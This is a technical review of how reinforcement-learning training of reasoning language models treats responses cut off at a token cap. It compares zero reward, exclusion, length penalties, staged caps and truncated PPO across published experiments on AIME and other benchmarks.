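The early drop in accuracy among finished responses under the other two rules does not necessarily mean that the model was reasoning worse. The same drop appeared in the first training stage of the team's Skywork-OR1-Math-7B model, where this accuracy fell sharply over the first 100 steps and then began to rise slowly. About 40% of responses in that run hit the cap at first, and most of the early gains came from finishing more often.

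A change in the set of responses that finish can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose 60% of responses finish and 80% of those are correct. If another 30% of responses start to finish and half of them are correct, accuracy among finished responses falls from 80% to 70%, even though none of the earlier answers got worse. The share of all responses that finish within the cap and are correct rises from 48% to 63%. The training curves can't show whether this accounts for the whole drop or the model had also begun to answer prematurely.

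Full exclusion had an even larger effect in the PPO experiments. Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for FrontierCS, a set of open-ended programming problems with partial credit for better solutions, using a cap of 32,768 tokens. Under full exclusion, the cut-off rate approached 100%. The few responses that finished scored increasingly well, but the average score over all responses stayed low. When the team repeated the comparison on competition mathematics with a cap of 8,192 tokens, the cut-off rate rose again, and scores fell both in training and on AIME 2024.

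The cut-off rate rose under full exclusion in all three comparisons, which covered two algorithms and two caps. This is the most consistent finding about exclusion. The reason for the much larger rise on FrontierCS is less clear. One possibility is that there is less reason to stop when the score can always be improved than when a problem has a single answer.

Full exclusion can also be self-reinforcing, because each additional cut-off response leaves less data to train on. He et al. suspect that this shortage held back their own run, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a run that stalled because exclusion removed most of the batch.

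### Accuracy with room to finish

A rule could damage eventual success without any sign in the training curves. To check, He and colleagues tested all three models on AIME 2024 with limits of up to 32K tokens. At 32K, where responses are rarely cut off, the three models were equally accurate.

This result counts against both kinds of exclusion. Full exclusion raised accuracy among finished responses during training, but the model was no better at solving problems once nearly every response could finish. The apparent gain probably came from leaving hard attempts unfinished. Giving cut-off responses zero reward did not lower accuracy at 32K, and it taught the model to use fewer tokens.

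During the first stage of training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which gave cut-off responses zero reward, the average response on AIME 2024 shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Accuracy stayed close to the starting model's when responses were limited to 32K tokens, about six times the trained model's average. If the trained model had often been answering before its reasoning supported an answer, accuracy should have fallen.

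One competition is a narrow test, though, and might miss a drop in accuracy on another. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, NVIDIA's model also went through a first stage with an 8K cap. After 1,200 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had barely changed, from 62.0% to 61.3%, but on AIME 2025 it had dropped from 48.4% to 44.6%. NVIDIA gave the model 64 attempts at each problem, and the paper puts the resulting sampling error on AIME 2024 at about 0.7 points, so a 3.8-point drop on a similar test is unlikely to be noise.

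The average training response in this stage shortened from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps, while test scores fell. The shorter responses seem to have lowered the scores. He and colleagues compared their three rules only on AIME 2024, so they could have missed a loss of this kind. Excluding cut-off responses may not prevent it, because NVIDIA seems to have excluded them in this stage.

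### Raising the cap in stages

Even if a tight cap on response length lowers accuracy at first, the model may recover once the cap is raised. To test this, He and colleagues compared two runs that both gave cut-off responses zero reward. One had a cap of 16K tokens throughout, while the other started at 8K and switched to 16K at step 540.

Responses in the second run began to lengthen as soon as the cap rose, and accuracy rose with them. Within about 500 more steps, the second run caught up with the first, at roughly 60% on AIME 2024. It also took about 100 fewer hours of training than the first run over 1,000 steps. The short responses learned under the 8K cap therefore did not persist after the cap rose. Length and accuracy also rose together in the second and third stages of training for the released Skywork-OR1-Math-7B.

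NVIDIA's team found that starting with a short 8K stage helped. Accuracy on AIME 2025 levelled off at 51.8% when training began at 16K, but reached 56.7% when the 16K stage followed the 8K one. The team's explanation is that the model had been imitating the long reasoning of a much larger model, and the tight cap pushed it into a more compact style that it could then extend to harder problems. Waiting for accuracy to recover before raising the cap did not help. The second stage ended at 56.7% after a first stage of either 1,200 or 1,600 steps, and at 54.8% after one of 2,300 steps.

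These experiments show that a model can recover from a short cap, but not which rule best prepares it for a longer one. He et al. report a second stage only for training without exclusion, so a model trained with update-only exclusion at 8K might have done better or worse at 16K.

### Exclusion at longer caps

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* tests the exclusion of cut-off responses at every training stage. At each stage's cap, NVIDIA's team trained two copies of the same model on mathematics problems, one with exclusion and one without, and tested both with a 32K limit. Exclusion was clearly better at 8K, where about 30% of responses hit the cap at first. Its advantage was smaller at 16K and almost gone at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without exclusion was better.

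For the last stage, the team also tested both models with a 64K limit. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes two versions of the LiveCodeBench programming test.

| Test | Exclusion, 32K limit | Zero reward, 32K limit | Exclusion, 64K limit | Zero reward, 64K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
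| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The DeepCoder project did not make this comparison, which shows a slight sign of the benefit the project credited to exclusion. On the two mathematics tests, the model trained with exclusion gained 2.2 points from the extra tokens, while the other model gained 1.6 and 1.3, but the model trained with exclusion still did not overtake the other. The mathematics gaps at 64K are small enough to be noise. The three-point gap on LiveCodeBench v6 is less likely to be noise, though it measures how well training on mathematics carried over to programming.

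The better rule must have changed partly because fewer responses hit a longer cap, which makes the treatment of cut-off responses matter less. That would explain a shrinking advantage but not a reversal. The test limit is a better explanation. In the 8K stage, the model could use four times as many tokens in the test as in training, so the test measured something close to eventual success. Zero reward penalised some responses that would have succeeded under the test limit. In the last stage, the cap and the main test limit were both 32K, so zero reward trained the model for exactly what the test measured. The team attributes the reversal to the more concise responses that the model learned when cut-off responses were kept. However, the training problems also changed between stages, so the cap is not the only possible cause.

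The results conflict directly at the 8K cap, where He and colleagues found no benefit from exclusion with a model of the same size and the same 32K test limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes its own result to the noise that wrongly penalised responses add to training. By that reasoning, exclusion should have helped He and colleagues more, because a larger share of their responses hit the cap. The choice of problems may explain the difference. NVIDIA chose fairly easy ones for its first stage, and cut-off responses to easy problems are more likely to have reached a right answer if allowed to finish. NVIDIA's starting model had also been fine-tuned on far more reasoning examples before reinforcement learning began.

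### Repetitive text among the excluded responses

In experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models, Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that excluding cut-off responses helped substantially with a cap of 8K tokens but little with a cap of 20K. At 20K, the models trained with exclusion wrote longer responses than those trained without it, while at 8K responses became shorter.

To explain the difference, the team looked at what the cut-off responses contained. A simple program searched backwards from the end of each response for repeated text. If it found enough, it classed the response as repeating itself and unable to stop. Such responses were more common among those cut off at 20K. This makes sense because a longer cap lets more sound reasoning finish, while an endless loop is cut off at any cap. Whether cut-off responses are mostly good reasoning or mostly gibberish is disputed, but this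 result suggests that the mix depends on the cap, and that the argument for exclusion in *DAPO* and DeepCoder is strongest when the cap is tight.

Liu, Liu and colleagues report that excluding cut-off responses reduced looping. As they trained the instruction-tuned model without exclusion, a growing proportion of its cut-off responses were repetitive. With exclusion, this proportion fell substantially. If the excluded responses are mostly loops, exclusion would be expected to make looping worse, because it removes the penalty for it. They suggest that penalising unfinished reasoning had damaged the model's ability to stop at the right point, and that exclusion protected this ability.

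The proportion of cut-off responses that are repetitive may also have fallen because exclusion added unfinished reasoning, without removing any loops. If 60 of 100 cut-off responses are repetitive and the model then produces another 100 cut-off responses that are not, the proportion halves to 30% although the number of loops is unchanged. Exclusion lengthened responses at 20K, so this could explain at least part of the fall. Measuring repetitive responses as a share of all responses would show whether loops became less common.

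The scoring may also have contributed. Weaker models in these experiments often reached the right answer and then kept writing aimlessly until they hit the cap. The paper classes some cut-off responses as correct, with a reward of 1. Keeping those responses in the update, rather than excluding them, would have reinforced the aimless text along with the answer. If this was the cause, a trainer who gives every cut-off response zero reward would not see the same increase in looping.

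Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend a training recipe, Lite PPO, that does not use exclusion. They argue that exclusion usually limits a small model's ability to produce long, complex responses, though this is hard to reconcile with the longer responses they saw at 20K. Lite PPO outperformed DAPO in their tests, but the two differ in several other ways, so this result is not evidence about exclusion.

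### Collapses under PPO

The evidence so far gives little reason to avoid zero reward. The main evidence against it is the FrontierCS experiment, in which the average reward collapsed repeatedly when Zhou and colleagues kept cut-off responses in the update. Update-only exclusion gave the highest reward of the three rules and a lower cut-off rate overall, but near step 160 its cut-off rate spiked and its reward dropped.

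Further runs made update-only exclusion look less reliable. The team used it to train three models on FrontierCS, each with a different starting point for the critic, and two collapsed. On competition mathematics, the model trained with update-only exclusion at first improved as fast as the one trained with zero reward, then collapsed.

The team's own method, EasyPPO, combines update-only exclusion with two changes to how the critic learns:

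- It gives less weight to problems whose responses receive widely varying scores. Without this change, those problems produce the largest critic updates, and much of what they contribute is noise.
- It splits each batch of responses into four parts and updates the critic on each in turn. The trainer limits the size of every update, so an extreme response can distort only the part that contains it.

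The table gives each method's best test score during training. In the third task, Search-R1, the model answers questions by searching a collection of documents over several turns.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with zero reward | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with update-only exclusion | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The first two rows show the effect of exclusion by itself. Exclusion raised the peak score by 1.0 point on FrontierCS and 2.3 on Search-R1, but lowered it by 3.3 on AIME 2024. On Search-R1, the scores of both of these methods later fell to nearly zero on all seven test sets. EasyPPO did not collapse on any of the three tasks or in any of its three FrontierCS runs.

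EasyPPO's stability therefore seems to come mainly from the changes to the critic. A further experiment on FrontierCS supports this. Every run used update-only exclusion, but only some included the first critic change. Those runs were stable whether the critic made one update per batch or four. Without the change, performance dropped and then recovered with one update per batch, and collapsed permanently with four.

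The comparison between EasyPPO and ordinary PPO is weak evidence about cut-off responses because it changes three things at once. Zhou and colleagues do not report a run that combines both critic changes with zero reward, so zero reward might have worked just as well with a more stable critic.

### Why the results on zero reward differ

Zhou and colleagues found training unstable on FrontierCS when cut-off responses received zero reward, whereas He and colleagues found zero reward harmless. The two experiments differ in algorithm, task, cap, reward scale and model, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Any explanation for the different results is therefore an inference, but the other PPO runs help narrow down the possibilities.

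Zero reward does not always fail when training uses a critic. On competition mathematics, with a task and cap close to those of He and colleagues, PPO with zero reward reached a higher peak than PPO with update-only exclusion, and only the latter collapsed. Long caps and partial credit also can't fully explain the failures, because PPO with zero reward collapsed on Search-R1, which has a cap of only 4,096 tokens and scores answers as right or wrong.

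The most plausible explanation is that training can collapse when it uses a critic, and that some tasks make this likely. GRPO calculates a new baseline from each group of responses, so an error in one step's baseline does not carry over to the next. PPO's critic learns gradually, so if the cut-off rate suddenly jumps, it keeps predicting high scores for many responses that now score zero until it catches up. In the meantime, the model learns from misleading advantages, which can push the cut-off rate even further from the rate reflected in the critic's predictions.

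Reward scale may matter for a similar reason. FrontierCS scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and vary much more on some problems than on others. GRPO evens out these differences by dividing by the standard deviation within each group. Ordinary PPO has no such step for its critic, but EasyPPO's first change adds one. This change stabilised training on FrontierCS, which is the best available evidence that uneven scores were part of the problem.

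The longer cap could make the problem worse. A response cut off at 32K tokens is four times as long as one cut off at 8K, and both teams averaged the loss over tokens. A burst of cut-off responses therefore has more weight in each update under the longer cap, unless finished responses also become four times as long.

If this account is right, the collapses on FrontierCS are weak evidence against using zero reward under GRPO, because GRPO has no critic. The missing experiment, PPO with EasyPPO's critic and zero reward on FrontierCS, would test this directly. If training stayed stable, the collapses would have had more to do with the critic than with the treatment of cut-off responses.

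## Controlled experiments on zero reward and penalties at a length limit

Some developers tighten the token cap on purpose, because short responses are faster and cheaper to generate. In most of the experiments below, a response that runs past a limit of a few thousand tokens scores zero, so training maximises success within that limit. The researchers then usually test the model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which comes close to measuring eventual success. If accuracy falls even in that test, the training limit has changed how well the model reasons as well as how much it writes.

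### Shorter responses and their price

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three open reasoning models on 2,470 competition problems. They capped responses at 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. They stated the current cap in the prompt and gave cut-off responses zero reward. The table gives results on AIME 2024 with a test limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
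|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.4% | 27.1% | 15,484 | 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 40.3% | 36.5% | 9,463 | 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8% | 72.5% | 13,822 | 7,631 |

For the first model, *ThinkPrune* reports half the length with a 2% drop in accuracy. The final version cut length by 64%, with a 2.3-point drop in accuracy.

Unlike the other two models, which lost more accuracy, the first had not already been through reinforcement learning. Training on competition problems usually makes such a model more accurate, so its small loss in accuracy probably combines a gain from training with a larger loss from the cap. Training a second copy on the same problems under a generous cap would have separated the two effects.

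The team's method of choosing its final models also kept the losses small. After each round, it kept the version with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on two earlier AIME competitions had fallen by no more than a tenth. With QwQ-32B, the team found that shortening responses past a certain point made accuracy drop sharply.

Tightening the cap in steps helped the smaller models. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview scored 36.5% after three rounds of tightening but 33.3% when the cap went straight to 2,000 tokens. Its responses were also slightly shorter after the three rounds. QwQ-32B did no better with gradual tightening.

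Even after training under a cap of 2,000 tokens, all three models averaged more than 5,000 tokens on AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can still reason at length when a problem is hard. A less flattering explanation is that GRPO provides no training signal on a hard problem if all 16 responses hit the cap, so the pressure to shorten comes from problems where some responses fit.

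### Whether better optimisation removes the cost

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 40,000 competition problems, giving zero reward to responses longer than 4,000 tokens. They argue that this scoring rule is sound and that accuracy suffers under a tight limit because of three flaws in the training procedure.

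The first was noisy advantages. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses got shorter. The team then divided the advantages by a single standard deviation for the whole batch instead of one per group. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher than under GRPO at a similar length.

The second problem was a fall in entropy, which measures how much the model's choices of next token vary. GRPO's limit on probability changes blocked updates to about 1% of tokens. Many of these were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28%, as *DAPO* did, stopped the fall.

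The third was a shortage of useful comparisons. At the start, all 16 responses scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mainly because they were all too long. Later, all 16 scored one on about 40% of the problems. The team used dynamic sampling, another *DAPO* technique, to replace both kinds of problem. Average length settled near 2,000 tokens, half the limit, without this step, but fell quickly and then grew back towards the limit with it.

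*DLER*'s theoretical explanation of the first problem is unconvincing. Its proof that a wider spread of rewards makes advantages more biased assumes that the average of 1/(standard deviation) grows with the spread, but it shrinks. A simpler explanation is that GRPO gives extra weight to problems with a low success rate. Under a tight limit, many hard problems have only one or two successful responses, all of them short, and GRPO reinforces these strongly.

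With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on AIME 2024 (55.4% before and 55.6% after) while its average response shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%, and its average response shrank from 16,916 tokens to 3,551.

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the released models separately and reported less favourable results, using the same 32,768-token limit but its own prompt and sampling settings. The 7-billion-parameter *DLER* model scored 50.6% on AIME 2024, against 55.1% for the original model, and 33.6% against 39.9% on AIME 2025. It matched or slightly beat the original on two easier tests. The smaller *DLER* model still scored higher than its own original on AIME.

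*DLER* itself reports a drop in accuracy with a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 under a limit of 6,000 tokens. The paper attributes the drop to public training data that was too easy for this model. Scaling down the largest parameter changes from training and adding them to the original model recovered the accuracy without more training. The combined model scored 66.7% with an average of 5,013 tokens, about half the original model's average.

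Accuracy per attempt can also hide a drop in how many problems a model solves at least once. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.3% of the problems at least once, while the *DLER* version solved 75.2%. The *DLER* version needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, but it produced them in 85 seconds, while the original took 221 seconds to produce 16. This makes the *DLER* version cheaper for a developer who pays by the second, but its lower score at 16 attempts suggests that training removed some long attempts that would occasionally have solved a hard problem.

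The lengths of the responses support that reading. In *DLER*'s analysis of AIME responses, the average number of reasoning steps fell from 245 to 108 for right answers and from 736 to 131 for wrong ones. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers. Cutting such an attempt short does no harm if it had no chance of succeeding, but the results with 16 attempts suggest that some could have succeeded.

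### Fast shortening, slow recovery

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in more detail, using about 200,000 GPU hours. Most of their experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO and the same problem set as *DLER*. They let responses run to 16K tokens but gave a reward of 1 only to correct responses of at most 4K. They then tested the models at length limits from 2K to 32K.

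In the first stage of training, the average response shortened rapidly, for example from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, and entropy fell. In the second stage, length stayed roughly level while accuracy recovered and entropy rose again. A developer who stopped at the end of the first stage would overestimate how much the limit reduces accuracy.

The recovery depended on the training problems. The team sorted them by how often the starting model succeeded in eight attempts. A model trained only on problems with a success rate of half or less collapsed. Its responses became extremely short, its entropy rose sharply and its test scores dropped. In the examples the team examined, the model had stopped double-checking its work. Training only on the easier problems was the most stable and gave about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on the full set.

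Wu, Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of right answers. They say GRPO makes this worse by giving extra weight to the occasional short success. Zero reward favours brief answers on problems the model rarely gets right, as in the earlier comparison of answering styles, but it should still favour the brief answers that are most often right. The spike in entropy suggests that the training also became unstable.

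Generating 24 responses to each problem instead of 8 made right answers easier to find. The model shortened its responses sooner and recovered more accuracy on mathematics, but the benefit on programming was marginal.

### Looking past the limit

Wu, Xu and colleagues let responses run past the rewarded limit, so for most overlong responses they could see whether the answer was correct. They used this information to compare five rules, with 24 responses to each problem. Under each rule, a correct response within the limit scored 1, and every other response either scored 0 or was excluded from the update.

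The objectives derived earlier help to explain the results. If excluded responses also stay out of the baseline, training on a single problem raises the average reward of the responses that remain. That average is

$$\frac{\text{short right answers}}{\text{all responses left in the update}}.$$

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* does not specify how it treated the baseline, so this is an assumption. Consider three made-up styles:

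- A *careful* model gives short right answers 60% of the time and overlong right answers 20% of the time. Its wrong answers are short 10% of the time and overlong 10% of the time.
- An *instant guess* is always short and is right 5% of the time.
- A *runaway* model gives a short right answer 19% of the time and a short wrong one 1% of the time. The other 80% of its responses are overlong and wrong.

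The table shows what each style would score, next to what happened in training.

| Rule | Careful | Instant guess | Runaway | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for all failures | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.19 | Short responses, accuracy recovers |
| Exclude all wrong | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Length collapses after about 400 steps |
| Exclude overlong right and short wrong | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.19 | Similar collapse |
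| Exclude all overlong | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Overlong, mostly wrong responses after about 200 steps |
| Exclude overlong right | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.19 | Longer and more accurate than under zero reward |

**Excluding all wrong responses** leaves only right answers in the update, some short and some overlong. They differ only in length, so training doesn't directly favor right answers over wrong ones. The model stopped reasoning and produced very short responses, which Wu, Xu and colleagues call the "short is correct" trap.

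The third rule has the same problem, though less obviously. It compares only short right answers with overlong wrong ones, so every short response in the update is right and every overlong one is wrong. The rule does not penalize short wrong answers, so under it an instant guess does as well as a perfect solution.

**Excluding all overlong responses** is the same as ordinary exclusion at a cap of 4K. Full exclusion raised the cut-off rate in the experiments by He and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, but nobody could see how the cut-off responses would have continued. In this experiment, responses could run to four times the cap, and the overlong ones were still almost all wrong. This counts against the idea that exclusion mainly protects sound reasoning that needs slightly more length. That idea may still hold at the start of training, before the model has learned that a failing attempt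 avoids the penalty if it runs past the limit.

Excluding only the overlong right answers avoids both problems. Wrong answers of any length still count as failures, but the model no longer loses reward for a long solution that works. If the careful model's overlong wrong answers became overlong right ones, its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.86 under this rule but stay at 0.60 under zero reward. The model trained under this rule wrote longer responses and did better on the tests than the one trained with zero reward. This is fairly direct evidence that zero reward holds back eventual success by penalising long responses that would have been right, though it comes from one small model and apparently from one run per rule.

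A trainer using an ordinary cap can't apply most of these rules. If every response stops at 4K, the trainer can only give all cut-off responses zero reward or exclude them all. The other three rules treat correct and incorrect overlong answers differently, so the trainer would have to continue each cut-off response or predict its outcome.

The team also tried stopping generation at 4K tokens and giving cut-off responses zero reward. This gave the best trade-off between accuracy and length of everything the team compared. The rewards are essentially the same as when responses run to 16K, so the difference must come from the text used in the update. Failed responses averaged about 4K tokens instead of 6K, and Wu, Xu and colleagues think this weakened the false link between length and failure.

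Training against right answers may also have contributed. When an overlong response reaches a right answer at 6,000 tokens and scores zero, the update makes its final steps less likely, including the answer itself. Under a hard cap of 4K, those steps never enter the update. A developer who only wants short responses therefore gains nothing from generating past the limit, which helps only if the trainer uses the extra information to avoid discouraging long right answers.

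### Penalties and bonuses for length

Unlike zero reward, some rules favour shorter answers even among those well within the limit. Wu, Xu and colleagues tested a rule from the Kimi k1.5 model that compares each response with the others in its group. Let $\tilde L$ run from 0 for the shortest response in the group to 1 for the longest. With the team's settings, the scores are

$$\text{right: } 1+0.4\,(0.5-\tilde L),\qquad \text{wrong: } \min\bigl(0,\;0.4\,(0.5-\tilde L)\bigr).$$

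A right answer scores between 0.8 and 1.2, and a wrong one between −0.2 and 0. This rule gave the best results when the test allowed only 2K tokens, but at 32K, accuracy stagnated or collapsed.

A reward rule called Laser gave a correct answer 1 point at any length, plus 0.4 if it was under 4K tokens. Accuracy at 32K tokens fell at first and then recovered.

The difference may be that under the Kimi rule, the longest response in each group loses points however short the responses become. A fixed limit affects few responses once most fit within it. *DAPO*'s graded penalty also starts at a fixed length, so shorter responses lose no points.

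In another experiment that fits this explanation, the team set the limit for Qwen3-0.6B at the 90th percentile of the lengths of correct answers, so about a tenth of correct answers always counted as failures. Accuracy improved under a test limit of 4K, but at 32K it was no better than with a fixed limit and sometimes worse.

*ExpThink* (2026) proposes grading later answers to each problem against the length of the shortest right answer so far. Every right answer keeps a positive reward, so a long correct solution never scores as badly as a failure. The trainer can grade only finished responses this way, so the method still needs a rule for those that hit the cap.

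More elaborate penalties have not clearly beaten zero reward. Hou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a tightening cap and with a Kimi-style penalty. Both methods reached 27.1% accuracy on AIME 2024, but responses averaged 5,631 tokens with the cap and 6,617 with the penalty. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a 4,000-token cap and another length penalty, EfficientReason, both scored 75.8% across four tests, with responses averaging about 5,860 tokens.

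Liu, Dong and colleagues combined their improved training procedure with several penalties. The penalties balanced accuracy and length differently, but none did better than the simple limit on both. The simple limit also trained faster, because the other methods had to generate full responses.

### Whether lost accuracy comes back

A model might recover its accuracy by learning to reason better within the limit or by having the limit raised later. *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility by varying the limit smoothly between 16K and 8K tokens over three cycles of 640 steps. Responses that exceeded the current limit without a right answer scored zero.

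For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell when the cap tightened and rose when it loosened. Accuracy at the end of the three tight phases was 33.3%, 38.1% and 40.4%, while average response length fell from 8,065 tokens to 7,093. After the final loose phase, accuracy reached 43.6% with an average of 10,049 tokens, compared with 28.2% before training. The test limit was 16K tokens, so these scores are a weaker measure of eventual success than those at 32K.

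When the cap dropped abruptly from 16K to 8K, accuracy fell sharply and did not recover while the cap stayed at 8K. It rose strongly once the cap returned to 16K. A smooth change caused a smaller drop, especially over a longer cycle. The word "wait", which often marks checking or backtracking, became less common in the tight phases and returned in the loose ones. The model seems to have used these habits less under a tight cap without losing them.

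A comparison model trained on a simpler schedule of 8K and then 16K did nearly as well, reaching 42.8% on AIME 2024. The repeated cycles therefore added little on that test, though they did no visible lasting harm. He and colleagues also found that a model recovered after an 8K stage once the cap rose to 16K.

*Anti-Length Shift* has the most useful comparison for models that stay under a tight cap. Wu, Chen and colleagues trained models of three sizes under caps of 4K and 8K. Under both caps, they also trimmed and rescored unusually long responses, but only when every response to the problem was correct. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 with a test limit of 32,768 tokens, and average length in brackets.

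| Model size | Before training | Cap of 4K | Cap of 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0% (15,498) | 43.1% (3,342) | 52.2% (5,151) |
| 7 billion | 55.1% (13,088) | 54.8% (2,958) | 62.6% (4,903) |
| 32 billion | 72.4% (10,299) | 65.3% (2,622) | 73.2% (4,151) |

At every model size, scores were eight or nine points lower with the tighter cap than with the looser one. Compared with the starting model, however, the smallest model gained 13 points under the 4K cap, the middle one showed no net change and the largest lost seven. Comparing only the small model before and after training would therefore make a 4K cap look harmless. This may be why so many experiments with models of this size report shorter responses with no drop in score.

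The loss was also mostly on hard problems. On the easier MATH-500 test, accuracy under the two caps differed by less than a percentage point at every model size. Trimming only responses to problems the model had fully solved also protected accuracy. When the team trimmed unusually long responses to every problem, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 52.2% to 47.8%, and its responses were barely shorter.

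Looser caps did much less damage to strong models. Wu, Xu and colleagues trained seven Qwen3 models with limits suited to their usual response lengths, such as 16K tokens for a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. None lost average accuracy on AIME 2025, and responses became 14% to 47% shorter. On private tests in ten subjects, the two largest models lost 0.3 and 0.7 points on average. Three of the seven became less likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in eight attempts, but the differences amounted to only one or two of the 30 problems.

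The models that recovered after the cap was raised had at most 7 billion parameters, and their lowest cap was 8K. None of these experiments later raised the cap for the 32-billion-parameter model trained at 4K, so it is unknown whether that model would regain the seven points it lost.

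## Continuing unfinished responses or estimating their outcome

Wu, Xu and colleagues could avoid penalizing long correct answers because they let responses continue past the length limit for reward. Most trainers stop generating a response at the cap, so to determine how it would have ended, they must resume it later or estimate its outcome from the unfinished text.

### Time limits before language models

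Researchers training simulated robots had to decide what a time limit meant before those training language models did. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates two cases. In the first, the limit is part of the task, as when a robot must travel as far as it can in 300 steps. In the second, the limit is used only for training, as when a researcher wants the robot to walk indefinitely but restarts it every 300 steps to give it varied practice. For language models, the first case corresponds to success within the cap and the second to eventual success.

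The two cases need different learning rules. After each move, the learner adjusts its estimate of the previous position's value towards a target $y$. Write $r$ for the reward just received, $s'$ for the new position and $\hat v(s')$ for the learner's own estimate of the reward still to come from there. When the limit serves only the training, the target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.}\end{cases}$$

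If the time limit is part of the task, reaching it counts as an ending, and the target at that step is the reward $r$ alone. In this case, Pardo and colleagues also give the learner the remaining time as an input, because the same position is worth less with one step left than with a hundred.

One of their tasks is a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and an episode stops after three moves. Suppose the learner starts two moves from the smaller goal and five from the larger one, and ignore discounting. Going to the smaller goal earns 20 − 2 = 18. Heading for the larger one uses all three moves and leaves the learner two moves away. If the learner treats the stop as an ending, that route is worth −3. If it adds the value of its last position, 50 − 2 = 48, the route is worth 45. In the experiment, the agent that added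 this value learned to go for the larger goal, while the standard agent always tried for the closest one.

The choice also affected behaviour near the limit. In a hopping task with a limit of 300 steps, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. This gained distance, but the agent would have fallen if the simulation had continued. An agent that used the second rule trained on episodes of only 200 steps and could then hop for at least a million steps. Throwing itself forward resembles a language model's last-minute guess, because both help only if the episode ends at the limit.

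For a language model trained with PPO, the second rule replaces the zero at the cap with the critic's prediction, $V(s_C)$. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set to 1, the advantage of the token at position $t$ changes from $-V(s_t)$ to $V(s_C)-V(s_t)$. If the critic predicts 0.5 at that token and 0.7 at the cap, the advantage rises from −0.5 to +0.2.

Pardo and colleagues warn that the rule needs reliable predictions, and recommend starting episodes from many positions. In the grid, the learner can learn that a position is worth 48 because other episodes start near the larger goal. But a language model's responses all start from the prompt. Under one fixed cap, the trainer never observes what follows a response of $C$ tokens, so the critic has to extrapolate from shorter responses. Censoring weights fail beyond a fixed cap for the same reason.

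### Training on responses before they finish

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the cap temporary. Its method, T-PPO, lets the model write up to 8,000 tokens of each response per training step. Unfinished responses continue at the next step, up to 24,000 tokens in total, while new prompts replace those whose responses have finished. The trainer updates the model on each step's new tokens without waiting for unfinished responses to end.

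For a response paused after $l$ tokens, the advantage is PPO's usual sum, stopped at the pause. The last term requires the critic's prediction for the text the model has just reached. Fan and colleagues assume that one more token would not change the prediction, so $V(s_l)=V(s_{l-1})$. Because they set $\gamma=1$ and give no reward before the final answer, the newest token's advantage is zero, and every earlier token's advantage comes only from changes in the critic's predictions.

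With $\lambda=0.95$, as in ordinary PPO, a token's advantage depends mainly on nearby changes in the critic's estimates, so pausing a response hardly affects tokens far from the pause. But if the critic's estimate rises after a wrong step, the update reinforces that step, and no final reward is available yet to correct the error.

Estimates are least reliable just before a pause. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) describes a large bias there and discards the affected steps. PPO's formula averages estimates that cover different numbers of future steps, and the longer ones are missing near a pause. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) shows that the usual formula gives the missing estimates' weight to the longest one available, and proposes spreading it across all the available ones. T-PPO can leave the newest tokens out of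 the update.

T-PPO trains the critic only on finished responses and their actual rewards. Zhou and colleagues' critic had the same restriction, but they fully excluded cut-off responses, so it never learned from them. In T-PPO, a response that pauses at 8,000 tokens can still finish in a later step, so the critic eventually learns from many long responses.

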